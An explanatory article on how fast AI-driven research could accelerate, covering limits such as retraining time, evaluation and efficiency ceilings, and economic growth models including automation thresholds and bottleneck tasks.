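In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI could speed up its own work by doing the research behind faster chips. Each doubling of chip speed would double the speed of the AI researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 6, then 3, then 1.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months.

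Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month. The first four take 22.5 months, and every later one takes a month. If each generation doubles efficiency, growth settles at a steady 4,096-fold a year. The asymptote has gone, but progress is still extraordinarily fast. Higher floors make much more difference:

| Shortest possible generation | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | Eventual growth in efficiency |
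|---|---|---|
| No floor | 24 months | No limit |
| 1 month | 38.5 months | 4,096-fold a year |
| 3 months | 72 months | 16-fold a year |
| 6 months | 126 months | 4-fold a year |

Ord's result rules out a mathematical singularity however low the floor is, but the practical effect depends on the floor's height. A one-month floor delays a millionfold gain in efficiency by just over a year. A six-month floor delays it by more than eight years, with efficiency growing only slightly faster than in recent software progress, which has been roughly threefold a year.

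The table assumes that each generation only doubles efficiency, but larger gains could make up for a slow loop. In Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay, efficiency stays finite but still grows double-exponentially. In the long run, the total number of doublings grows by a factor of *r* with each delay. With *r* = 1.39 and a delay of three months, that total would rise about 3.7-fold each year. However, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, points out that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. Checking each new system may also require more resources.

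Some loops are already very short. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, though Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method could take decades.

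Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might pass through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI replaced people and the time between AI generations fell. It would then continue at a fast exponential rate once that time could fall no further, and finally level off near some ceiling. Even the middle phase could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

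### How much would retraining slow it down?

Training a leading model takes about three months, according to *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought. If every new generation needed a run that long, retraining would set a minimum time between generations, which would rule out an asymptote. But developers can use better training algorithms to shorten the run instead of making the model more capable. When training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time.

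The note's central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to *p* = 1.2. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, used entirely to halve the training time, and so lowers *p* to about 1.17. If the first doubling again takes 12 months, efficiency would be doubling every 3 months after about 83 months, instead of 70 without retraining. Retraining delays faster accelerations proportionally more. If two doublings were enough without retraining (*p* = 1.5), adding a third would lengthen the wait from 31 months to 44.

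This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought's spreadsheet model instead starts when AI has just automated AI research and training runs are still long. Software efficiency initially doubles every two to six weeks, and the model calculates how long efficiency takes to reach infinity.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
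|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion from software alone take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that one is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter first, or developers find large gains without a new training run, such as through better use of tools.

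The delay could be longer than the spreadsheet's estimate if systems have to be retrained from scratch, because in the model new training always adds to what the system has already learned. The note's argument that training runs can keep getting shorter also depends on developers being able to spread training over enough chips at once. If some steps have to happen in sequence, training time can't fall below some minimum, and the process never reaches infinity.

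### Experiments and evaluation

Faster thinking does not remove every delay. Even very fast digital researchers working on new chips would have to wait for manufacturing and experiments, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI.

Evaluation is a related obstacle, because an AI system that changes itself needs some way to tell whether the change helped. Tests designed by people may not work for abilities beyond human level, and the tests would have to improve as quickly as the systems. Genewein and colleagues warn that without better tests, self-improvement could stall or even make the systems worse. AI could help write and run the tests, but nobody has shown how to make them both general and reliable for such abilities. Governments or companies might also deliberately slow the process after an accident,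 though competition would discourage this.

Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. Keeping chip progress on its historical trend takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that the effective supply of compute grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Software improvements alone would take longer to achieve this, because the tenfold figure includes better chips and more spending on them. The comparison also leaves out the experiments that research requires.

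### How far could efficiency rise?

Even a very fast loop stops when there is nothing left to improve. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop progress long before any limit on intelligence itself. The best possible neural network might be much less efficient than some other kind of AI, and the best silicon chip might be far below the physical limits of computing. Training data might also lack the information needed for some skills.

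A ceiling on efficiency limits the total gain more than it shortens the acceleration. With *p* = 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, efficiency rises 1,000-fold in just under 40 months and a millionfold in 41. With *p* = 1.2, those gains take about 69 and 87 months. A low ceiling could also stop a slow loop before it became fast. If efficiency could rise only 100-fold, the doubling time with *p* = 1.2 would never fall below about five months. These figures exclude any slowdown before efficiency reaches the ceiling, though one could begin well before then.

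*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify the whole process. It simulates what happens after AI takes over AI research, with compute held fixed. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the gains that came from extra compute.

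The ceiling is among the weakest inputs to these estimates. In a comment on the article, one of its authors explained that it came from asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and having reviewers check the guesses. The author called the result "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was far larger than in the simulations. A critic had argued that a wider range of ceilings would make very large explosions more likely, and the author thought it a fair point. A wider range could also include lower ceilings, which would make small explosions more likely too.

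Ord is more sceptical. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he argues that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. AI research includes choosing which experiments to run and inventing new kinds of systems, and he thinks current AI has not shown it can do either. Even so, he considers five years of progress in one year dangerous, because people would have less chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Davidson and Houlden consider a temporary speed-up of that size plausible, and it requires neither an asymptote nor an especially high ceiling.

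## When would faster AI research raise growth in the whole economy?

When a rich country produces more, it can build more machines, but it does not get more workers. If production needs both, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the number of workers stays the same. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, the economy could use its output to get more of everything production needs, and the gains would stop shrinking.

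*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) worked out what this implies for AI, and much of the later literature starts from its models. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the models in this literature, whose results range from a moderate rise in growth to infinite output at a finite date.

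### How automation changes the growth rate

The standard production function is

output = *A* × *K*^θ × *L*^(1−θ),

where *A* is now technology in the whole economy, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. If capital rises by 1 percent, output rises by θ percent. Aghion and colleagues build on a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which θ reflects the share of tasks that machines do. It also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which is roughly 0.4 today.

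If capital doubles while labour and technology stay the same, output rises only 1.32-fold when θ is 0.4. If the economy always invests the same share of its output, each unit of capital then yields about a third less new investment, so capital grows about a third more slowly. This slowdown is smaller when θ is closer to one.

| θ | Output after capital doubles | Capital's growth rate, compared with before | Long-run growth per person if technology improves 1% a year |
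|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 66% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 times | 76% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 87% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | 93% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 times | 100% | keeps rising |

The third column ignores depreciation, the loss of capital through wear and obsolescence. The last column is *g* ÷ (1 − θ), where *g* is the growth rate of technology. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. The higher θ is, the more the new capital adds to output.

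When machines do every task, output is simply *A* × *K*, and its growth rate is

*g* + *s* × *A* − *d*,

where *s* is the share of output invested and *d* is the rate of depreciation. Suppose capital is worth three years of output (so *A* is one-third), the economy invests 25 percent of output, and capital loses 5 percent of its value each year. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 4.3 percent. The growth rate then rises as *A* does, but it takes about 140 years to reach 30 percent. If AI research raised the growth of technology to 10 percent a year, growth would start at about 13 percent and pass 30 percent in under 12 years. Full automation of production is therefore not enough for rapid explosive growth in this example, and the speed of research makes most of the difference.

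Output in this example grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues show that also automating research can produce hyperbolic growth, because more capital then produces more ideas as well as more goods.

In Zeira's model, automation raises both growth and capital's share of income. But both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation. One explanation is that people invented new tasks as quickly as machines took over old ones, so θ never rose. Another is that spending shifted towards work that machines could not do.

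### Could AI workers be enough without better technology?

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which technology never improves but AI systems can do people's jobs. Labour has an exponent of 0.7 in their production function, and it includes both people and AI systems. The economy can spend its investment on ordinary capital or on more AI workers. They find that output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

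cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7).

They estimate this cost from how much computing the human brain does. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, published in 2020, is 10^15 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar spent on AI hardware buys around 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so hardware to match one brain costs about $15,000. At that price, the economy would have to invest at least 20 percent of output, in line with what Western countries have historically saved. The required share would be 9 percent if an AI worker cost $5,000 and 46 percent if one cost $50,000.

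The brain estimate could easily be wrong by more than that, and the calculation assumes AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. It also assumes depreciation is far below 30 percent a year. If chips and other capital lost 20 percent of their value annually, the required investment share at $15,000 would rise from 20 to about 33 percent. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, although prices have been falling for decades, and they find that delays of a few years in turning investment into AI workers reduce growth only slightly. In a simpler model that Hanson published in 2001, growth also rose from 4.3 percent a year to roughly 40 percent, the rate at which computing capacity was then improving.

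### Returns to research outside software

Software is only one of the technologies that AI could improve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, in many fields and found that it had fallen in almost all of them, including chip research.

Chips nevertheless have by far the highest returns to research. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, so β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2. If duplicated effort is not a problem, the returns to research, *r*, are 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so each doubling of research effort doubles chip density five times. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity fell quickly because research effort grew unusually fast, not because chip ideas were unusually hard to find.

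In the whole US economy, technology improved by only about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. An early version of the paper estimated β at 3.4. The published version revised this to 3.1, which gives an *r* of 0.32, so doubling research effort produces about a third of a doubling in technology.

| Field | β | *r* = 1 ÷ β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
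| US companies listed on the stock market | 0.9–1.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn yields | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Allowing for duplicated effort hardly changes the result for chips. With λ at 0.75 instead of one, research productivity falls by 5.1 percent a year, which makes β about 0.15 and *r* = 0.75 ÷ 0.15, still about 5. A bigger worry is that these estimates in effect divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort. For the chess program Stockfish, that shortcut gave 2.4, while a fuller analysis gave 0.83. The shortcut should work better for chip research, which has a much longer and steadier record, but the estimate of 5 is still an extrapolation from past chips to future ones.

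An *r* of 0.32 would be far too low for research to sustain its own acceleration. But if output can buy both machines and research, the two effects add up. A 1 percent rise in output then pays for 1 percent more capital, which raises output by θ percent, and 1 percent more research, which raises technology and output by another *r* percent. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic if

θ + *r* > 1.

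With *r* at 0.32, this holds whenever θ is above 0.68. If machines can do all the work and doubling every input doubles output, θ is one. Scarce land or energy could lower θ, but it would have to fall by about a third to prevent hyperbolic growth. Explosive growth therefore doesn't require *r* to be above one in software or any other sector.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century are about even. They warn against high confidence because the models are applied to conditions nobody has observed. Some economists think institutions such as property rights explain growth better than the number of researchers does. If they are right, adding AI researchers might raise growth less than these models predict.

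Growth can also become hyperbolic before machines do every task. Suppose machines take over a share *f* of people's tasks in both production and research. Capital's exponent then rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × *f*. Under the partial-automation model in Aghion and colleagues, 1 percent better technology eventually leads to 1 ÷ (0.6 × (1 − *f*)) percent more capital, and 1 percent more capital leads to 0.32 × *f* percent better technology. Growth is hyperbolic when the product of these two effects is above one, which happens when *f* is more than about 65 percent.

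### Two feedback loops

The 65 percent threshold is based on treating AI as ordinary capital, like a tractor. But AI can also do research that makes AI itself cheaper and better. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI helps to improve software and chips, which provide more AI labour for further research. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more chips and research.

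The amount of AI labour depends on the number of chips, how good they are, and how efficiently the software uses them. We can find the combined strength of the loops by tracing the effects of a 1 percent rise in AI labour. Let *f*S, *f*H, *f*A and *f*Y be the shares of tasks that AI has taken over in software research, hardware research, general research and production.

- Software research effort rises by *f*S percent. Davidson and colleagues take *r* to be about 1 for software, so software efficiency also rises by *f*S percent.
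- Hardware research effort rises by *f*H percent. With an *r* of 5, chips get 5 × *f*H percent better.
- General research effort rises by *f*A percent, which improves technology by 0.32 × *f*A percent. Capital accumulation then magnifies the effect on output by 1 ÷ 0.6, where 0.6 is the labour share, and 0.32 ÷ 0.6 = 0.53. The higher output pays for 0.53 × *f*A percent more chips.
- AI labour in production directly raises output by 0.6 × *f*Y percent. Capital accumulation turns this into *f*Y percent, which again pays for more chips.

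Adding these up gives the total further rise in AI labour. If the total is more than 1 percent, each round of feedback is larger than the one before, and growth is faster than exponential. The condition is

1 × *f*S + 5 × *f*H + 0.53 × *f*A + *f*Y > 1.

Automation matters most in hardware research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the impact of automating one in production. But the weights in the condition give a ratio of five, and ten is closer to the ratio between hardware research and general research.

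Forethought's earlier note *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. If the figure of 5 for hardware were certain, fully automated chip research would exceed the threshold by a factor of five, and the chance for that loop would be much closer to 100 percent.

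### How much automation is enough?

If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to 7.53, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.53, or about 13 percent. Automating all software research and nothing else gives exactly 1, which is on the threshold but not above it. Adding just 5 percent of the tasks in the other three areas raises the total to

1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.33.

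Three-quarters of the extra 0.33 comes from hardware research.

Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold for explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent makes growth explosive. At 8 percent, a 1 percent rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and the effect soon dies out. At 12 percent, each rise is 90 percent as large as the last, so the total is far larger.

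The 13 percent figure depends mainly on the 5 for hardware. The table changes some weights and leaves the others as they are.

| Change to the weights | Share of tasks AI must take over everywhere |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Software 0.4 instead of 1 | 14% |
| Hardware 2.5 instead of 5 | 20% |
| Hardware 1 instead of 5 | 28% |
| No progress in hardware | 40% |
| No progress in hardware or software | 65% |

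The last row gives the threshold for AI as ordinary capital. Most of the drop from 65 to 13 percent therefore comes from assuming that chips will keep responding to research as they have since the 1970s.

The result for full software automation with 5 percent automation elsewhere is much more sensitive to the software weight. Small-scale experiments imply an *r* of only about 0.4 for software, which lowers the total from 1.33 to 0.73. Growth would then rise but not explode.

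The shares in the condition are harder to raise than they look, because this kind of production function weights each task by its share of spending. Automating even 13 percent of production tasks means that labour's share of income falls from 60 to about 52 percent and stays there. Past automation mostly did not have that effect, although machines have taken over much more than 13 percent of the work that people did in 1800. A list of the tasks that AI can do would exaggerate *f*Y if those tasks became so cheap that people spent very little on them, or if people moved into new kinds of work.

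### How soon could growth explode?

Just above the threshold, explosive growth could be slow to arrive because each round of feedback is barely larger than the last. Davidson and colleagues note that output could take many decades to diverge. They simulated three cases above the threshold. The third column of the table shows how many times AI labour must double, in the long run, for its effects to double output once, calculated from the weights.

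| Tasks AI has taken over | Total feedback | Doublings of AI labour per doubling of output | Simulated time to a "singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% everywhere | 0.98 | 5 | none |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | no effect on output | none |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 4.3 | about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 3.3 | about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 13 | about 6 years |

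The main text of the May 2026 version swaps the 9 and the 16. The note to its figure is correct, since more automation should make the date earlier.

Automating all software research gives the earliest date, though not the strongest feedback. The total feedback determines whether growth explodes, but the timing also depends on how fast each technology is improving when the process starts. Software is already improving quickly, and automating all of its research ties it directly to the rapid growth of AI labour, which probably explains why this case is faster than 20 percent automation everywhere.

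"Singularity" here means growth of more than 200 percent a year, not infinite output. An economy growing at that rate would double in under eight months. In the six-year case, AI does only 5 percent of the tasks in production and general research, so growth in AI labour adds very little to growth in the rest of the economy. Doubling output once would take 13 doublings of AI labour, a more than 8,000-fold increase. For output to triple in a year, AI labour would have to grow more than a millionfold in that time. Hyperbolic growth would produce such an increase in very little time, but real AI development might first reach a ceiling on efficiency or a minimum time between AI generations.

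The dates also depend on how fast growth is assumed to be at the start. Davidson and colleagues assume that the economy begins on a balanced growth path, where everything grows at a steady rate, and they make that path fast enough to match recent AI progress. But recent AI progress has not come from such a path. According to their column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If chips improve by 35 percent a year, better chips explain less than a third of that growth (on a logarithmic scale), and the rest comes mainly from buying more of them. Spending on chips cannot keep growing so much faster than the economy.

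An appendix to the paper gives a slower calibration. The dates depend heavily on the starting speed. If every initial growth rate were halved, each stage would take twice as long, and the six years would become at least twelve (ignoring depreciation). The threshold would stay the same, because it depends only on the returns to research, the labour share and the shares of tasks automated.

The simulation uses investment rates of 41 and 25 percent. The higher rate is about twice the 20 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu consider normal for Western countries. Lower investment would also delay the explosion, because each rise in output would pay for fewer chips, but it wouldn't change the threshold, because the percentage responses would be the same. Investment might rise to such high rates if AI made it more profitable, but it would have to do so early enough to affect a six-year forecast.

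GATE, a richer model from Epoch AI, supports a similar conclusion. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges in GATE more easily than they expected. They contrast such results with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years. On his view, neither feedback loop would have much effect within the decade.

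Davidson and colleagues' main result also leaves out bottleneck tasks. They assume that enough AI labour in the automated tasks can make up for any shortage of people in the others, so AI could drive output towards infinity while doing only 15 percent of the work. If the remaining 85 percent held output back, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and the growth from AI could trail off, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

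## How much would the tasks AI cannot do hold growth back?

Extra AI labour in some tasks often can't make up for a shortage of people in others. If AI made architectural drawings free, people would still have to lay the bricks, and a hospital with unlimited scan readings would still need someone to perform surgery. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot do and that other tasks cannot replace, so it limits total output however cheap everything else becomes.

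### Why spending moves to the tasks that remain

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. Farms and factories produce far more per worker than they used to, yet their share of GDP has fallen, while the share of services such as teaching and nursing has grown. A teacher today may teach no more children than one did in 1967, but schools have to pay wages that compete with those in other jobs, so teaching becomes more expensive relative to food or televisions, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues apply this idea to AI and conclude that essential work that is hard to improve could hold growth back, however good an economy gets at everything else.

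The elasticity of substitution between automated and other work determines how much the tasks AI cannot do hold growth back. If it is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of automated work raises its relative use by only 0.5 percent, so its share of spending falls.

| Quantity of automated work | Total output | Share of spending on automated work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
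| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

The tasks AI cannot do would limit growth in the way that walking limits a journey that takes an hour by train and an hour on foot. A faster train shortens the journey, but even an instantaneous one would only halve it.

### How much is free work worth?

Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If tasks that take a share *s* of spending become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

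(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one and output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its former level. That is twofold if half of spending goes on the free tasks, and tenfold if 90 percent does.

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
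| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 38 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 512 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

The gains rise without bound as σ approaches one. When σ equals one, the value used for the 13 percent threshold for explosive growth, making even one task free and unlimited would make output unlimited.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1 percent richer if it is 0.3. These estimates cover only the work that software does now. Better software that let machines take over other jobs would raise *s*.

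Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that can be done remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, making this work free raises output by only 19 percent (their paper reports 18). Charles Jones gives the same figure in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. But in his calculation, the free work makes up half of the economy's inputs. With σ at 0.3, making half of the inputs free would raise output by 35 percent, so a gain of 19 percent implies a σ of only 0.2. Both calculations leave out what office workers would produce after moving to other jobs.

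The choice of σ therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer papers that find 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because companies can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. Nobody has measured the elasticity for a change as large as a third of the economy's work becoming free.

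The history of computers fits a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because prices fell faster than use grew. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The main reason for caution in comparing AI with computers is that an AI system that could make such decisions would take over some of the work that has limited the value of computers.

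### What past automation suggests

Automation can continue forever without speeding up growth. Aghion and colleagues show this with a model economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows at a steady rate, and in their example capital's share of income settles at about a third, even though people do a shrinking share of the work. This could explain why growth and the labour share were stable in the twentieth century.

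Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly machines had taken over tasks by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had automated each one, decade by decade. In US private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

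Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on productivity and incomes. They assumed that the tasks automated at any time use, on average, at least as much labour as the rest. The results imply that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened, however much they improved at the old ones.

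These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The 87 percent falls to 57 percent if the elasticity, σ, is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at steady growth. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

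In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, growth in this case is higher and reaches 13 percent, enough to double output in less than six years. Both versions start at more than 4 percent growth, about twice the actual US rate.

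Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year if the population grows 1 percent a year. The simulation's feedback from automation to research and back has a strength of 0.95, and anything above one would be explosive. At a strength of 0.9, the long-run growth rate would be 9 percent. Growth takes so long to approach these rates that they are of little use for forecasting this century, but they show that a small error in measuring past automation could turn a moderate long-run forecast into an explosive one.

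Jones draws a milder conclusion in the essay and the talk than the slow simulation might suggest. He suggests that US growth might have slowed without electrification, antibiotics and the internet, and that AI might likewise only keep it at 2 percent a year. But he thinks AI will change the world much more than the internet did, over about 30 years instead of five. He also warns that harm could arrive sooner than the benefits, because raising output requires improving nearly every essential task, while damage to just one, such as running the financial system, can be very costly.

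### Could research be aimed at the bottlenecks?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about their paper, objects that companies would direct research at the bottleneck tasks, because those would be the most valuable to automate. Companies have long had this incentive, but productivity in care and teaching has risen slowly even though both have been expensive for decades. The objection is stronger if AI makes research much more effective.

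The post also notes that the simulation has no separate stock of AI workers that could multiply quickly, and no loop in which AI improves AI. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, while in practice AI could help an electrician or a nurse work faster. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure chosen by judgement. If AI tools raised this to 5 percent, the remaining tasks would limit growth much less, even if machines never took them over.

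Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, instead predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The author expects general-purpose robots by then and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In that case, the main bottlenecks would be resources such as energy, and it would hardly matter how well machines could substitute for human labour. The robot forecast is one person's opinion, and it accounts for almost all of the difference between the two growth forecasts.

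### Why GATE gives much faster growth

Epoch AI's GATE model also has an elasticity below one, but its growth rates are far higher. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of the tasks people now do. Explosive growth requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of those tasks.

One reason is that GATE's default settings imply an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. But Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still accelerated greatly with much tighter bottlenecks. The acceleration comes mostly from the number of AI workers, which grows rapidly as the economy builds more chips and improves both chips and software.

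Investment in the model is also far higher than in the real world. The technical paper *GATE* (2025) explains that an imaginary planner makes the investment decisions. The planner aims to maximise people's consumption over time and, in the default version, knows exactly what AI will be able to do. It would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, when $500 billion was considered a huge commitment.

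In the default simulation, the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They therefore tried a version with three obstacles: investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, AI developers receive only part of the benefit from their research, and people whose tasks are automated never move to other tasks. Growth is then 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two obstacles reduce initial AI investment only to about 15 percent of world output, so even this cautious version assumes far more spending than has happened.

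The technical paper lists other simplifications. GATE puts all human tasks on a single scale, and AI can do more of them as computing power grows. The model does not distinguish physical from mental work, so it includes no separate delay for developing and building robots. It also leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated to AI, which lowers its forecasts.

### The speed of automation

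Jones and Tonetti's model differs from GATE most in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. The 30 percent in GATE is a share of the tasks people do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people do only 19 percent of all tasks, so automating 30 percent of those would raise the automated share from 81 to about 87 percent. At the historical rate, this would take about 20 years.

In their framework, if capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows by roughly

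*x* ÷ (1 − σ),

where *x* is the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. People's own improvement at their tasks adds a little more. This formula lets workers move to the tasks that remain, so the gains are larger than in the calculations for free software and office work. With *x* at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, it gives growth of 2.4 percent, close to what has happened. The table applies it to the automation of 30 percent of the tasks that people do now.

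| Elasticity | Total rise in output per person | Growth per year if it takes 20 years | If it takes 5 years | If it takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold | 2.6% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 3.6% | 15% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 2.4-fold | 4.6% | 20% | 35% |

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.6 nearly doubles the growth rate, while automating the same tasks in three years instead of 20 raises it about sevenfold. So growth could be very fast for a few years even with strong bottlenecks, as long as the economy can also build the machines that quickly.

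Sustaining fast growth is harder. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. For output per person to double each year, they would have to take over 38 percent. Automating a constant fraction each year gives only exponential growth, so the fraction has to keep rising for growth to be faster than that. Davidson and colleagues find that faster-than-exponential growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This could happen if higher output paid for more research, which then automated tasks more quickly. It does happen in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, but takes decades.

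### Tasks that machines never take over

If machines can never do some essential task, the acceleration has to end. As everything else becomes abundant, nearly all spending moves to that task, and total output can rise only as fast as people get better at it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year.

How soon this limit matters depends on the share of spending that goes to tasks that always need people. If that share is 5 percent and σ is 0.5, output can rise 20-fold before it stops growing, which is a little over four doublings. If the share is 0.1 percent, output can rise 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings. With σ at 0.3, these limits fall to 3.6-fold and 19-fold. Moving displaced workers into the remaining tasks would raise all these limits but not remove them. An economy could therefore double several times in quick succession and then almost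 stop growing.

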